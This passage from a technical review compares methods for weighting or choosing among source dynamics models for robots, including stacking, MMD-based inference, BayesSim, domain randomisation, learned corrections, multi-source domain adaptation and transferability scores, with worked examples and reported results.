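Stacking also handles duplicate models well. Yao and colleagues drew data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and gave both methods eight models with means from 1 to 8. When they added more copies of the model with mean 4, Bayesian averaging shifted weight towards it and predicted worse, but stacking's predictions stayed the same. This matters for a robot with, for example, five nearly identical simulators of one warehouse and only one of another.

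Stacking can be unstable with very few observations. In the example with eight models, it predicted better than Bayesian averaging except at extremely small sample sizes. For models with free parameters, Yao and colleagues found that their fast approximation to leaving out each observation in turn was poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter.

### Replacing likelihood with a robust distance

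Likelihood can give a single strange observation a very large influence. If the robot slips and slides back 0.4 m, the log-likelihoods under the two floor models differ by 12 nats in favor of carpet, which cancels the evidence from six average steps on hard floor. Neither model allows for slips, so the difference between their tiny probabilities is weak evidence about the floor.

Dellaporta, Knoblauch and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Simulator-based Models via the MMD Posterior Bootstrap*, measure fit by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead. It compares real data *x* with simulated data *y* using a similarity function such as

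*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2*ℓ*²),

where *ℓ* sets how close two values must be to count as similar. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

One method gives the observations random weights, finds the simulator settings that minimise the discrepancy from the weighted data, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting settings measures the uncertainty. A robot could do the same with several fixed models, each time picking the one nearest to the weighted data.

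An observation far from everything the simulator produces has a similarity close to zero and therefore little influence. With *ℓ* = 0.2 m, the backward slide counts for about 1/300 as much as an average step on hard floor. In a test with 200 observations, 10% of them far from the rest, Dellaporta and colleagues' estimates stayed near the correct values, while those from a version based on likelihood were far off.

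This robustness could be dangerous for a robot. The first slip on an icy floor also looks like an outlier, and a method that discounts it may discard the only warning the robot gets. The method is also slow for use during deployment. The test with 200 observations took nearly two minutes to compute on average, and one with 2,000 observations from a model of interacting genes took about two hours.

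### Five, 50 and 500 observations

The floor where steps average 0.8 m allows a direct comparison, because neither floor model deserves most of the weight there. The table gives the approximate chance that one of them gets over 99% of it anyway, if the steps are independent and the robot starts with equal weights:

| Method | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 30% | 75% | 92% |
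| Tempering, power 0.2 | almost never | 10% | 61% |
| BayesBag, *M* = *N* | 5–10% | 2% | 2% |
| Stacking | 30% | almost never | almost never |

Tempering with a fixed power works best at five steps, but it only postpones overconfidence, and it also delays correct choices. On a floor that really is hard, Bayes' rule takes two or three average steps to reach 99%, while tempering with a power of 0.2 takes about twelve.

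BayesBag does less harm in that situation, since five typical steps on hard floor still give the right model about 99% of the weight. But five steps give it little to resample. Each resample contains only 3.4 different steps on average, and if all five original steps happen to be longer than 0.8 m, every resample will favour hard floor.

After five steps, stacking is no better than Bayes' rule and often puts all its weight on one model. After 50 steps, its weight on hard floor is typically within about 0.11 of the ideal one half, and after 500 steps, within about 0.04.

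For the robust distance, Dellaporta and colleagues prove a limit on the expected discrepancy between the fitted simulator and reality. Without prior information, it exceeds the smallest achievable discrepancy by at most

2/√*n* + 2√(2(*n* − 1)/(*n*(*n* + 1))).

The limit is 1.93 for five observations, 0.67 for 50 and 0.22 for 500. With the similarity function above, the discrepancy cannot exceed 1.41, so the limit is uninformative at five observations.

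None of these methods supplies a missing model. On deep sand, where steps average 0.3 m, five average steps give the carpet model a lead of 25 nats over the hard-floor model. Tempering with a power of 0.2 reduces the lead to 5 nats, which still gives carpet a probability of 99.3%. BayesBag and stacking also put nearly all the weight on carpet, because almost any sample of steps on sand fits the carpet model better than the hard-floor model. The robust distance also ranks carpet first.

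### Use on dynamics models

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from ordinary statistical problems, such as regression and evolutionary trees. None of the papers by Grünwald and van Ommen, Huggins and Miller, Yao and colleagues, or Dellaporta and colleagues reports a test on a robot. Jewson calls the field new and fast-moving, and notes that more data generally does not remove the effects of a wrong model.

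*Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning* (Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to dynamics models. Its agent learns a neural network that can simulate transitions but cannot give their probabilities. The agent therefore replaces the likelihood with exp(−*S*), where *S* is a score that compares real transitions with simulated ones. After each episode, it updates its beliefs, draws several possible models and plans for the best average result across them. The main purpose was to manage without a likelihood, not to correct overconfident weights on a list of source models.

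Two methods described earlier come closer to a test. MLEMTRL's experiments on Chain used the same objective as stacking, though only in simulation. RoboAda's running score amounts to tempering that gives older evidence less weight. But RoboAda's experiments compared it with using a single hypothesis, so they don't show how much of its benefit came from weakening the evidence.

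## What has transfer from simulation to real robots shown?

Most of the methods so far choose from a short list of models. A typical simulator has unknown settings that vary continuously, such as mass, friction or the delay between a command and the motor's response. This makes it an infinite family of source models, one for each combination of settings, so the posterior weights become a posterior density over the settings.

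A continuous family of models fills the gaps between individual models, as mixing the parameters of the two floor models does. It still can't represent a floor outside its range or a fault that none of its settings describes. Roboticists estimate the settings from real data, train for many settings at once, or do both. Some recent methods also learn what the simulator leaves out.

### BayesSim

A simulator can generate a trajectory for any settings, but it usually can't give the probability of a particular trajectory, so the robot can't compute a likelihood. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, got round this by training a neural network to work backwards from trajectories to settings. Their method has five steps:

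1. Draw many settings *θ* at random from a chosen range and run the simulator with each.
2. Reduce each trajectory to a few summary statistics *x*: the mean and variance of the changes in state, and how closely each change follows each action.
3. Train the network to output a probability distribution *q*(*θ* | *x*), made of several overlapping bell curves, by maximising the average of ln *q*(*θ* | *x*) over the simulated pairs.
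4. Run the real robot, compute the same statistics and feed them to the network, which returns an estimated posterior over the settings.
5. Train a policy in the simulator, drawing new settings from this posterior at the start of each episode.

If the settings in step 1 come from a distribution other than the prior, step 4 also multiplies the network's output by the ratio of the prior to that distribution.

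The posterior can contain several explanations at once. In the pole-balancing problem, a long, light pole can behave much like a short, heavy one, and the estimated posterior covered both.

In these experiments the "real" trajectories also came from a simulator, run with the correct settings, so the method always had correct settings to find. Some settings were still hard to recover. In a task where a robot arm slides a puck across a table, the method assigned the true friction about ten times the probability density that a uniform guess would. For the length of the pole, it did hardly better than a uniform guess.

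Estimating the friction in advance helped most when the robot had little chance to adjust during the task. When the arm could keep pushing the object and correct its mistakes, a policy trained on the full range of friction worked very well. When the arm usually had only one shot at sliding the puck to the goal, a policy trained that way did very badly, and one trained on the estimated posterior earned more reward at friction values near the true one.

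*A Bayesian Treatment of Real-to-Sim for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Antonova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) extended BayesSim to real cloth and rope. The robot wiped a table, wound a rope onto a spool and flung a cloth into the air. The software that tracked points on the cloth often swapped them between video frames, which worsened the estimates from existing versions of BayesSim. The researchers got much better estimates by treating the points as random samples from the cloth's surface, so that their order no longer mattered. They also warn that many simulators of deformable objects can't match real behaviour exactly, so a policy should train on a range of simulator settings rather than a single best estimate.

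### Training for many settings at once

Domain randomisation means training across many randomly chosen simulator settings, and it needs no data from the target. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) suggested that, with enough variety in training, the real world may look like "just another variation". They trained an object detector only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm.

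Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analysed when the same idea works for dynamics. They assume that the real environment is one of *M* simulators, but the robot doesn't know which. Training finds the policy with the highest average reward across all of them. The policy has a memory, so it can adjust its behaviour as its history reveals which simulator it is in. Compared with the best policy for the real environment, its total loss is at most of the order of

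*D*√(*M*³*H* log(*MH*)),

where *H* is the number of steps in the task. *D* limits how long the robot needs, on average, to get from any state to any other by the fastest policy. Since the worst possible loss is *H*, the loss per step shrinks roughly as 1/√*H*. If the task is 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit on the loss per step is about a tenth as large.

The core of the proof is that if some policy loses at most *C* in every simulator, its losses across all *M* simulators total at most *MC*. The policy from domain randomisation has the lowest average loss, so its total is also at most *MC*. No loss can be negative, so it loses at most *MC* in the real environment.

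Chen and colleagues then construct a policy with a small *C*. If every pair of simulators differs clearly for at least one state and action, the policy tries those states and actions, rules out simulators until one remains, and acts optimally for it. The bound then grows only as a power of the logarithm of *H*. This is likelihood-based selection again, except that the robot chooses its early actions to tell the models apart.

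The proof adds up losses only over the *M* simulators, so it guarantees nothing if reality isn't one of them. It also assumes that the robot can always return to any state, which it can't do after breaking a leg on the stairs. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to *H*. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, which matter most for safety.

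For a continuous range of settings, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability that a random draw lands close to reality. Doubling the range of each of ten settings to be safe cuts that probability by a factor of 1,024, which makes the main term 1,024 times as large if nothing else changes.

### Fitting the range to data

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a compromise that uses data already collected from the target. It fits a normal distribution *p* over the settings by maximising

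Σ ln [average over *θ* drawn from *p* of P(next state | state, action, *θ*)],

and then trains a policy on settings drawn from *p*. The average is inside the logarithm, as in stacking. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, the centre of *p* converges to the true settings and its spread shrinks to zero.

Their proof assumes that reality is one of the simulator's settings and that no other distribution over settings would produce the same transitions. The first assumption fails for the walking robot if, for example, the floor is hard and the steps vary by 0.4 m, but the simulator fixes this variation at 0.2 m. The best-fitting distribution of average step lengths is then centred on the correct 1.0 m, but its spread is about 0.35 m instead of zero. The robot would train for floors where steps average anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7 m, although it will only walk on a floor where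 they average 1.0 m.

### A wide range and a wrong fit

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, compared several of these approaches on a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg. The robot had to walk with a 15 kg load, or on a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The policies trained in one simulator, and a different simulator stood in for the target. The table gives the share of walking commands that each method completed without a failure:

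| Method | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range (load up to 3 kg, friction 0.4–1.2) | 3% | 54% |
| Wide range (load up to 20 kg, friction 0.05–1.5) | 0% | 0% |
| Wide range, plus inferring conditions from recent motion | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator fitted to target data | 96% | 0% |
| Dynamics model learned from target data | 97% | 99% |

The wide range covered both targets, but the policy trained on it made the robot crouch and walk on its knees. Dai and colleagues counted this as failure because the task required upright walking, so the zeros don't mean that the robot kept falling over. Another policy, trained on the same range but able to infer its conditions from recent motion, did much better. This fits Chen and colleagues' emphasis on memory.

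The fitted simulator's load estimate was accurate enough for the policy to succeed, but its friction estimate for the slippery floor was 0.89, when the true value was 0.25. A policy trained with that friction value failed on every command. The narrow-range policy, which used no data from the target, completed more than half of them, so fitting the simulator caused negative transfer.

Dai and colleagues blame a biased estimate but don't isolate the cause of the bias. The simulator could represent a friction of 0.25, so its friction range did not cause the bias. The two simulators may handle contact differently, and the fit may have changed the friction to compensate. The same error would occur if a walking robot had a weak battery and its simulator could vary only the floor. The robot's shorter steps would look like the effect of a softer floor, and it would then adapt its gait to carpet while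 walking on a bare floor.

### Estimates at the edge of the range

If the true value lies outside the allowed range, the posterior concentrates near the closest limit. Suppose the simulator allows average steps from 0.6 to 1.0 m and the robot takes ten steps on deep sand, averaging 0.3 m. With a uniform prior, more than 95% of the posterior then lies between 0.60 and 0.64 m. The limits make the estimate wrong and also make it look more precise, because they reduce the posterior's standard deviation from 6.3 cm to about 1.2 cm.

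Kamaras, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2025), in *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real*, treat such piling up as a warning. In a simulation of predators and prey with four unknown rates, they set ranges for two of the rates that excluded the true values. BayesSim's estimates of the other two rates also got worse, even though their ranges included the true values. Starting with a very wide range instead caused many simulations to fail and made the estimates less reliable.

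Their remedy, called EDGE, starts with a moderate range and widens it when necessary. After each round of BayesSim, it adds up the posterior probability in the outer tenth of the range on each side. If either total exceeds a small threshold, typically 0.5%, EDGE moves that edge outwards by 20% of the range, up to a physical limit. It then runs more simulations and repeats the process. The threshold is so low that EDGE also widens the range when the data are merely uninformative, since a posterior spread evenly over the range would put 10% in each outer tenth.

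Kamaras and colleagues tested EDGE on a real robot arm that swung a silicone strip to knock the top cube off a stack of six. For each of four strips that varied in length and softness, the method estimated both properties from one real swing and 1,500 simulated ones, then trained a policy in simulation. A swing lasted at most 16 steps, which left little time to adapt during it.

They report better performance on three of the four strips, with four runs for each combination of policy and strip. The clearest gain was on the shortest, stiffest strip, where both estimates had clustered at the edges. The policy from the original range did better on the fourth strip, which was short and very soft and already well covered by that range.

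Performance on the longest strip improved less than the headline result suggests. The new policy for that strip moved more steadily, but too slowly to have its full effect on the top cubes. A policy made for a different strip earned the maximum reward on the longest strip in two of four runs, though Kamaras and colleagues judged its behaviour useful in only one.

The original estimate for that strip suggested a length beyond the upper limit of 305 mm, but the strip was really 290 mm long. Something other than the range must have been wrong, such as the simulated density or stiffness. Piling up at a limit is a useful sign of a mismatch, but it doesn't identify which part of the simulator is wrong, and widening the range can let the estimate move further from the true value.

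### Adding what the simulator leaves out

Neural Fidelity Calibration, from Yu and Liu (2025), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, gives the missing physics a place of its own. It models the real robot as

next state = simulator's prediction with settings *ψ* + learned correction + noise.

The method also estimates the error in the robot's map of the ground, because even a good simulator predicts badly if its terrain is wrong. For a wheeled robot on rough ground, it infers 13 physical settings, a 15-number correction to the motion and a 128 × 128 grid of height errors.

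A neural network learns in simulation to infer all of these settings and corrections from two seconds of motion and a terrain map. During deployment, a detector compares the robot's recent motion with normal motion and starts a round of adaptation only if the recent motion seems abnormal. The method then draws many plausible combinations of these settings and corrections, loads them into parallel simulators and retrains the policy there. Each round of retraining takes 0.2 seconds.

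Yu and Liu tested it on a real four-wheeled robot with a broken front-left axle. The estimated damping of that wheel was close to zero, as it should be for a wheel that spins freely, and the estimated friction of all four wheels was about 0.4 on snow. The robot then had to follow a figure-eight course over snow, mud and wet grass, with 27 runs for each method:

| Method | Success on rough ground |
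|---|---|
| Policy retrained directly on the real data | 26% |
| BayesSim-style estimate of the settings | 48% |
| Calibrated settings only | 52% |
| Calibrated settings plus learned corrections | 70% |

The improvement from 26% to 70% is large enough to be convincing. The learned corrections account for the last 18 points, or five runs, which could be chance. A real benefit is more likely because, in simulation, removing the corrections lowered the reward for all five robots tested, on both flat and rough ground. The drop ranged from 0.03 for a humanoid to 0.34 for a four-legged robot on a normalised scale. On laboratory floors, every method completed every run, even with a broken axle, so calibration only made the motion smoother there.

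Yu and Liu caution that a short trajectory may not determine the settings and corrections uniquely. A flexible correction can account for an effect that should be attributed to a setting, or the reverse. The network also learns the corrections from artificial disturbances within bounds that an engineer chose, so a fault outside those bounds would again be outside the family.

### A gait that worked only in the model

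For the last row of their comparison, Dai and colleagues replaced the simulator with a neural-network dynamics model. They pretrained the model in simulation, updated it with about 30 minutes of data from the target and then retrained the policy entirely inside it. The policy can then practise without risk to the robot, but the result depends on how accurately the model predicts movements that the robot has never made.

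In one test, the model had learned from data collected with a single well-trained policy, and it predicted that a new policy would walk steadily at a constant speed. When Dai and colleagues ran the new policy in a detailed physics simulator, the robot collapsed immediately. The test did not involve a real robot, but an engineer relying on the model's prediction would have had no warning against trying the gait on one.

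A competent policy rarely comes close to falling, so its data contain little about how falls begin. A model can therefore have a high likelihood on those data and still be badly wrong about a new gait. Retraining the policy makes this worse, because it can exploit the model's errors, just as it can exploit a simulator's.

More varied data helped a great deal. Dai and colleagues kept the amount of data at 40,000 transitions but collected it with different numbers of policies, many of them only partly trained. The retrained robot's normalised reward was 0.15 with one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320.

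They also trained several prediction heads, which are separate output networks on one shared model, and penalised the policy for going where the heads disagreed. On the slippery floor, this raised the success rate from 78% to 94%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the success rate to 60%, because the policy hardly changed. Success was 94% with imagined walks of 2 seconds but fell to 13% with walks of 20 seconds, as prediction errors built up.

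On the physical robot, the retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the heavy load and in all five on an oiled plastic sheet. The original policy failed every time. The fitted simulator and the wide-range policies failed in simulation and were not tested on the physical robot. To collect the data, Dai and colleagues ran 20 policies on the robot under the same difficult conditions. They describe these policies as controllable but don't report how often the robot fell, and they leave safer data collection to future work.

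### Updating one pretrained model

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) describes SimDist, a method that also starts from a single model pretrained in simulation, whereas FAMLE first picks the best of several starting points. The model has separate parts that compress the robot's observations, predict what will happen next, and estimate the reward and long-term value of each predicted outcome. On the real robot, only the part that predicts what will happen next keeps learning. The robot plans by simulating many action sequences in the model and favouring those with the highest predicted return.

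Levy and colleagues argue that the frozen parts transfer well because they only have to rank outcomes correctly. For example, a peg near its hole is better than a peg on the floor, whatever the friction. In their experiments, performance collapsed when they also let the part that compresses observations change, because the frozen reward and value estimates no longer matched their inputs.

Levy and colleagues tested SimDist on two assembly tasks with a robot arm, and on a four-legged robot that had to cross soft foam and a Teflon-covered slope. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as the best alternative. The alternatives were mainly methods that retrain a policy directly or imitate demonstrations. SimDist was not compared with a fitted simulator or with a choice among several models, so the results don't show whether starting from one model is better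 than starting from several.

As in Dai and colleagues' work, the pretraining data had to include mistakes. In simulated peg insertion, the success rate was 90% with a mixture of expert movements, errors and recoveries, but 10% with the same amount of purely expert data. The frozen parts also limit how far the robot can improve, because the robot can't learn to prefer one outcome to another if both have the same estimated value.

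Another false prediction of safety occurred on the slope, this time with a physical robot. Before the update, the model predicted that the robot's front foot would stay in place on the Teflon, but the foot slipped. After the update, the model predicted the slip, and its average prediction error on a held-out trial fell from 0.076 to 0.019. The robot had to collect the data for that update on the slope, where it planned its first steps with the old model, which predicted firm footing.

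## What has domain adaptation shown about combining and choosing sources?

Domain adaptation takes a predictor trained on one data distribution and adjusts it to work on another with few or no labels. Most of the research deals with images and text, but it covers two problems that a robot with several source models also has. A single set of weights for combining the sources may not suit every situation, and the robot needs an efficient way to tell which source will work best.

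### Why one set of weights can fail

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, showed that averaging predictors with fixed weights can be useless even when each predictor is perfect on its own source domain. Their example has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and the right answers are 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. One source domain contains only *a*, and its predictor always outputs 1. The other contains only *b*, and its predictor always outputs 0. Neither predictor makes any errors in its own domain. If the first predictor has weight *z* and the second has weight 1 − *z*, the weighted average outputs *z* for both inputs, so its error is 1 − *z* on *a* and *z* on *b*. In the target, *a* and *b* are equally common, so the average error is 1/2 whatever *z* is.

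If a car spent half its time in Britain and half in America, and mixed its traffic models of the two countries with fixed weights, as MLEMTRL does, no choice of weights would work in both countries.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh's solution is to let the weights depend on the input:

weight of source *i* on input *x* = *zᵢDᵢ*(*x*) / Σ *zⱼDⱼ*(*x*),

where *Dᵢ*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in source *i* and the *zᵢ* are fixed starting weights. This is Bayes' rule applied to the question of which domain the input came from. Suppose a certain road sign appears in 8% of British scenes and 1% of American ones. With equal starting weights, a car that sees the sign gives the British model 8/9 of the weight. In the two-input example, the rule always picks the right predictor.

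These weights don't depend on outcomes, so the car could use them before it meets any oncoming traffic. But a dynamics model gives the probability of the next state, not of the current one, so the car would also need a record of which situations each source covered. The rule also requires the inputs to differ between sources. If carpet and hard floor look the same to a walking robot, its weights stay at their starting values.

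### What the theory guarantees

Suppose each source predictor has an average loss of at most *ε* in its own domain, and the target is a mixture of the source domains. If the learner knows the mixture proportions and uses them as starting weights, the combined predictor's loss is also at most *ε*. The proof assumes a convex loss, such as absolute error, for which the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the individual losses. Summed over all inputs, this bound becomes an average of the sources' losses in their own domains, so it is at most *ε*.

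If the learner doesn't know the proportions, it can use equal starting weights, and the limit for *k* sources is then *kε*. The main theorem says that some single set of starting weights keeps the loss almost within *ε* for every possible mixture. Those weights depend on the right answers, however, which the learner doesn't have. If the weights must work for any answers consistent with the sources' low losses, the limit is 3*ε*. For sources with a loss of 5%, the limits are:

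| Starting weights | Two sources | Five sources |
|---|---|---|
| True proportions of the mixture | 5% | 5% |
| Equal | 10% | 25% |
| Chosen to work for any mixture and any consistent answers | 15% | 15% |

The last row improves on equal weights only when there are more than three sources, and a robot may not have that many.

The theorem shows that good weights exist, but not how to find them in practice. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) explains that finding them meant solving a difficult fixed-point problem. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) report that an efficient algorithm followed in 2018. Their own method needs only the source predictors and unlabelled data from each source.

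Mansour and his co-authors tested the rule on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware, predicting each rating from the text. They estimated *Dᵢ* with simple language models. On an equal mixture of the four categories, the rule clearly beat a fixed average. But the rule used the true proportions of the mixture, which a newly arrived robot would not have.

### Targets that are not mixtures

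A follow-up by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, extends the guarantee to any target. The loss is at most

(*dε*)^((*α* − 1)/*α*) × *M*^(1/*α*),

where *M* is the largest possible loss and *d* measures how far the target is from the nearest mixture of the sources. More precisely, *d* is 2 raised to the power of the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with a parameter *α*. KL divergence is the member with *α* = 1, but the formula then reduces to *M* and guarantees nothing.

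In the simplest version, *α* goes to infinity. If no input is more than *r* times as common in the target as in the nearest mixture, the loss is at most *rε*. No tighter bound is possible without knowing where the errors are. For example, a predictor that is wrong on 1% of inputs will be wrong 20% of the time in a target where those inputs are 20 times as common. If the target contains an input that no source produces, *r* is infinite and there is no guarantee.

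In one experiment, the data formed four clusters and each of the two sources was missing a different cluster, so no mixture of the sources matched the target. Each source's predictor misclassified at least one quadrant. The input-dependent rule avoided this by using different predictors in different quadrants.

Most of the theory assumes that each input has the same right answer in every domain. If each source's right answers differ from the target's by at most *δ* on average over the target's inputs, the limit rises by *kδ*. This assumption is a serious restriction for dynamics models, because the same command has different results on ice and on carpet. The assumption holds only if the robot's state description includes whatever causes the difference.

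### State-dependent weights over dynamics models

Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2021), in *Contextual Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Domains via Deep Mixtures-of-Experts*, apply a similar idea to control. They combine source dynamics models as

P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ *bᵢ*(*s*) P*ᵢ*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*),

where a neural network computes the weights *bᵢ*(*s*) from the current state. The network learns from transitions in the target by maximising the log-likelihood of this mixture. This is MLEMTRL's objective with weights that vary from state to state. After each transition, training moves the network's output towards the posterior weights from Bayes' rule.

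Each source also comes with a policy, and the weights determine which policies influence the agent in each state. The agent doesn't plan with the combined model. In a method called MAPSE, the agent sometimes copies the action of a source policy drawn according to the weights. In MARS, it learns its own policy but receives a temporary bonus for matching the actions of highly weighted source policies.

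Gimelfarb and colleagues tested both methods in simulation:

| Task | Source models |
|---|---|
| Cross a 30 × 30 maze with four rooms | Four, each correct for only one room |
| Balance a pole on a cart while the surface changes from rough to slippery | All rough; all slippery; a longer pole with a constant medium force |
| Land a spacecraft, with all reward delayed until the end | Hovering; landing; landing a craft with a tenth of the mass |

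MARS learned faster than the competing methods in all three tasks. It also found better policies than those methods and than learning without transfer. A competing method that ignored the state settled on the same source policy in every state and performed poorly.

In the spacecraft task, the ground changed at random in every episode, so the source models could not accurately predict contact with it. Gimelfarb and colleagues report that the weights still settled on a sensible choice of sources. A likely reason is that errors shared by all the models have little effect on the weights.

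Performance suffered much more when a source was missing. When Gimelfarb and colleagues removed one of the four sources from the maze task, every transfer method did worse on average than learning from scratch. The remaining sources still covered three of the four rooms correctly. But because the weights had to add up to one, the agent still relied on those sources in the fourth room, where their advice was bad. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest adding a model learned from the target to the mixture, but they did not test this.

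The method also needs far more data than a robot has when it first enters a room. The experiments ran for about 10,000 transitions in the pole task and over 100,000 in the other two. A robot entering a second room has no transitions from it yet, so its first weights there depend on how the network generalises from the first room.

### Reusing source data instead of source models

An agent that still has the data from its earlier sites can reuse individual transitions. Tirinzoni, Sessa and colleagues (2018), in *Importance Weighted Transfer of Samples in Reinforcement Learning*, give each source transition the weight

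*w* = P_target(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) / P_source(*s*′ | *s*, *a*),

and train on all the source and target data together. A transition counts for more if it is more likely in the target than where the agent recorded it. Suppose the walking robot is now on carpet and has old data from a hard floor. A recorded step of 1.0 m gets a weight of 0.14, while an unusually short step of 0.7 m gets 2.7.

Rewards have separate weights, so the agent can keep only the useful part of a transition. In one test, where the agent had to swing up a two-link pendulum, one source had the same goal but very different dynamics, and the other had similar dynamics but a different goal. The method kept almost all the rewards from the first source and discarded those from the second.

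Computing *w* requires a model of the target, which the agent lacks on arrival. Tirinzoni and colleagues estimate the target and source models with Gaussian processes and deliberately overestimate the noise. As a result, the agent uses many source transitions while its target model is poor and discards more of them as the model improves.

Their most practical test simulated a new water reservoir, which provides only one observation a day. The agent had 30 years of simulated data from each of six other reservoirs, with different inflows and priorities. It outperformed a hand-written expert policy almost immediately. A rival method, which selects relevant transitions and then treats them as if they came from the target, started well but got worse.

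### Guarding against overconfident weights

Input-dependent weights can be overconfident too. Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei (2025), in *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging*, note that fitting them by maximum likelihood tends to favour whichever model was most confident about the observed outcome. Their method, IA-BMA, starts from a prior that favours cautious models. When there are two possible outcomes, the prior multiplies a model's weight at a new input by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to one of the outcomes, and by a similar factor for each training input. The factor for the new input favours a model that predicts 50% over one that predicts 99% by about 25 to 1. A neural network then learns weights that balance this prior against the fit to the data.

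Slavutsky and colleagues prove that IA-BMA's average log score is at least that of any rule that picks one model per input, minus a penalty. The penalty is the average of −ln(the weight IA-BMA gives the model that the rule picks). If that weight is always 80%, IA-BMA loses at most 0.22 nats per prediction. The proof uses only the fact that a weighted average of probabilities is at least as large as any one of its weighted terms, so it would work for any weights and doesn't show that IA-BMA's are good.

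The experiments provide better evidence. IA-BMA did best on at least one measure in all seven experiments, which included cancer drug responses and credit-card fraud. In predicting bicycle rentals, it explained 79.4% of the variance, compared with 77.4% for ordinary Bayesian averaging and 70.6% for maximum-likelihood weights. The benefit was sometimes tiny, as with house prices, where IA-BMA explained 84.4% and an equal average explained 84.0%. None of the experiments involved control.

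### Scoring sources with a few labels

An engineer choosing among dozens of pretrained image classifiers may not have time to adapt each one to the target. Transferability scores are meant to predict which classifier will work best after adaptation. Most require some labelled target data.

LEEP, one of the best-known scores, uses the source classifier's original labels, even if they have nothing to do with the target. *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) gives the calculation for *n* labelled target examples:

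1. Run the source classifier on every target input *xᵢ* to get a probability *θ*(*xᵢ*)*_z* for each source label *z*.
2. Compute the joint frequency of each target label *y* and source label *z*, P(*y*, *z*) = (1/*n*) Σ *θ*(*xᵢ*)*_z*, summing over the examples labelled *y*.
3. Divide by the total frequency of *z* to get P(*y* | *z*).
4. Average ln Σ P(*yᵢ* | *z*) *θ*(*xᵢ*)*_z* over the examples, where the sum runs over the source labels.

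Suppose a classifier trained on cats and dogs has to distinguish lions from wolves. If it gives every lion a 90% probability of being a cat and every wolf a 90% probability of being a dog, its LEEP score is ln(0.9² + 0.1²) = −0.20. If it gives every animal a 50% probability of being a cat, the score is −0.69, which is no better than guessing.

LogME uses the classifier's internal features instead of the source labels. It fits a Bayesian linear model from those features to the target labels and computes the log marginal likelihood per example. This is the same kind of score used to compare simulators with unknown settings, except that here the features come from the source.

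### How reliable are the scores?

Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, compared five scores in 715,000 experiments, which varied the available sources, the target and the measure of success. In one set, the sources were copies of one network trained on 17 different datasets for labelling every pixel of an image. In the other, they were 19 different networks trained on the same images. The table gives the share of experiments in which each score was the best of the five:

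| Score | Choosing among training datasets | Choosing among network designs |
|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56% | 17% |
| H-score | 18% | 3% |
| GBC | 13% | 6% |
| LEEP | 9% | 1% |
| NLEEP, a variant of LEEP | 4% | 73% |

The score that worked best for one job worked worst for the other. A robot choosing among models from different sites is doing something closer to the job of choosing among datasets, for which the results were also less stable. When only the target changed, the rankings of the five scores had an average correlation of just 0.23.

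More recent work is even less encouraging. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, tested how well six scores rank a standard set of 11 image classifiers. They measured agreement with the true ranking on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect), with more weight on the top places. LogME did best of the six, averaging 0.57. A fixed ranking that put large networks first, whatever the target, scored 0.91.

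The fixed list did so well because one large network came first on eight of ten datasets. Singh and colleagues designed the list to exploit this pattern, so 0.91 overstates what a guess made in advance would achieve. But when they removed the four largest networks, every score fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets. The size of a lead was also hard to interpret. On pictures of pets, a LogME lead of 0.09 could mean an accuracy difference of 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points.

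Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, tested how much the rankings depend on the target sample. They drew random subsets of eight medical datasets, the smallest with about 27 ultrasound images, and kept the proportions of each diagnosis the same. Small changes to the sample changed the rankings from seven scores, and these rankings agreed poorly with the true order after adaptation. The true order itself depended on the performance measure.

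Small samples cause problems for some scores. H-score has to estimate how all of a network's features vary together, and Claßen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the score becomes unreliable when features far outnumber examples. A robot comparing complicated models after a few steps has a similar shortage of data.

### Checking a source without labels

Even if the target has no labels, an engineer can check whether its inputs resemble a source's training data. *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes one score for this, ETran, which averages ln Σ exp(feature) over the target inputs, where the sum runs over the network's features. A high value suggests that the inputs are similar to the training data.

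A source model can be wrong in a new environment even when the inputs resemble its training data. For example, Indian roads might resemble the data used to train a British traffic model because cars keep left in both countries, but the model might still be wrong about when drivers give way. A check that uses only unlabelled scenes can't detect this error, so it is better at ruling out a source than at confirming one.

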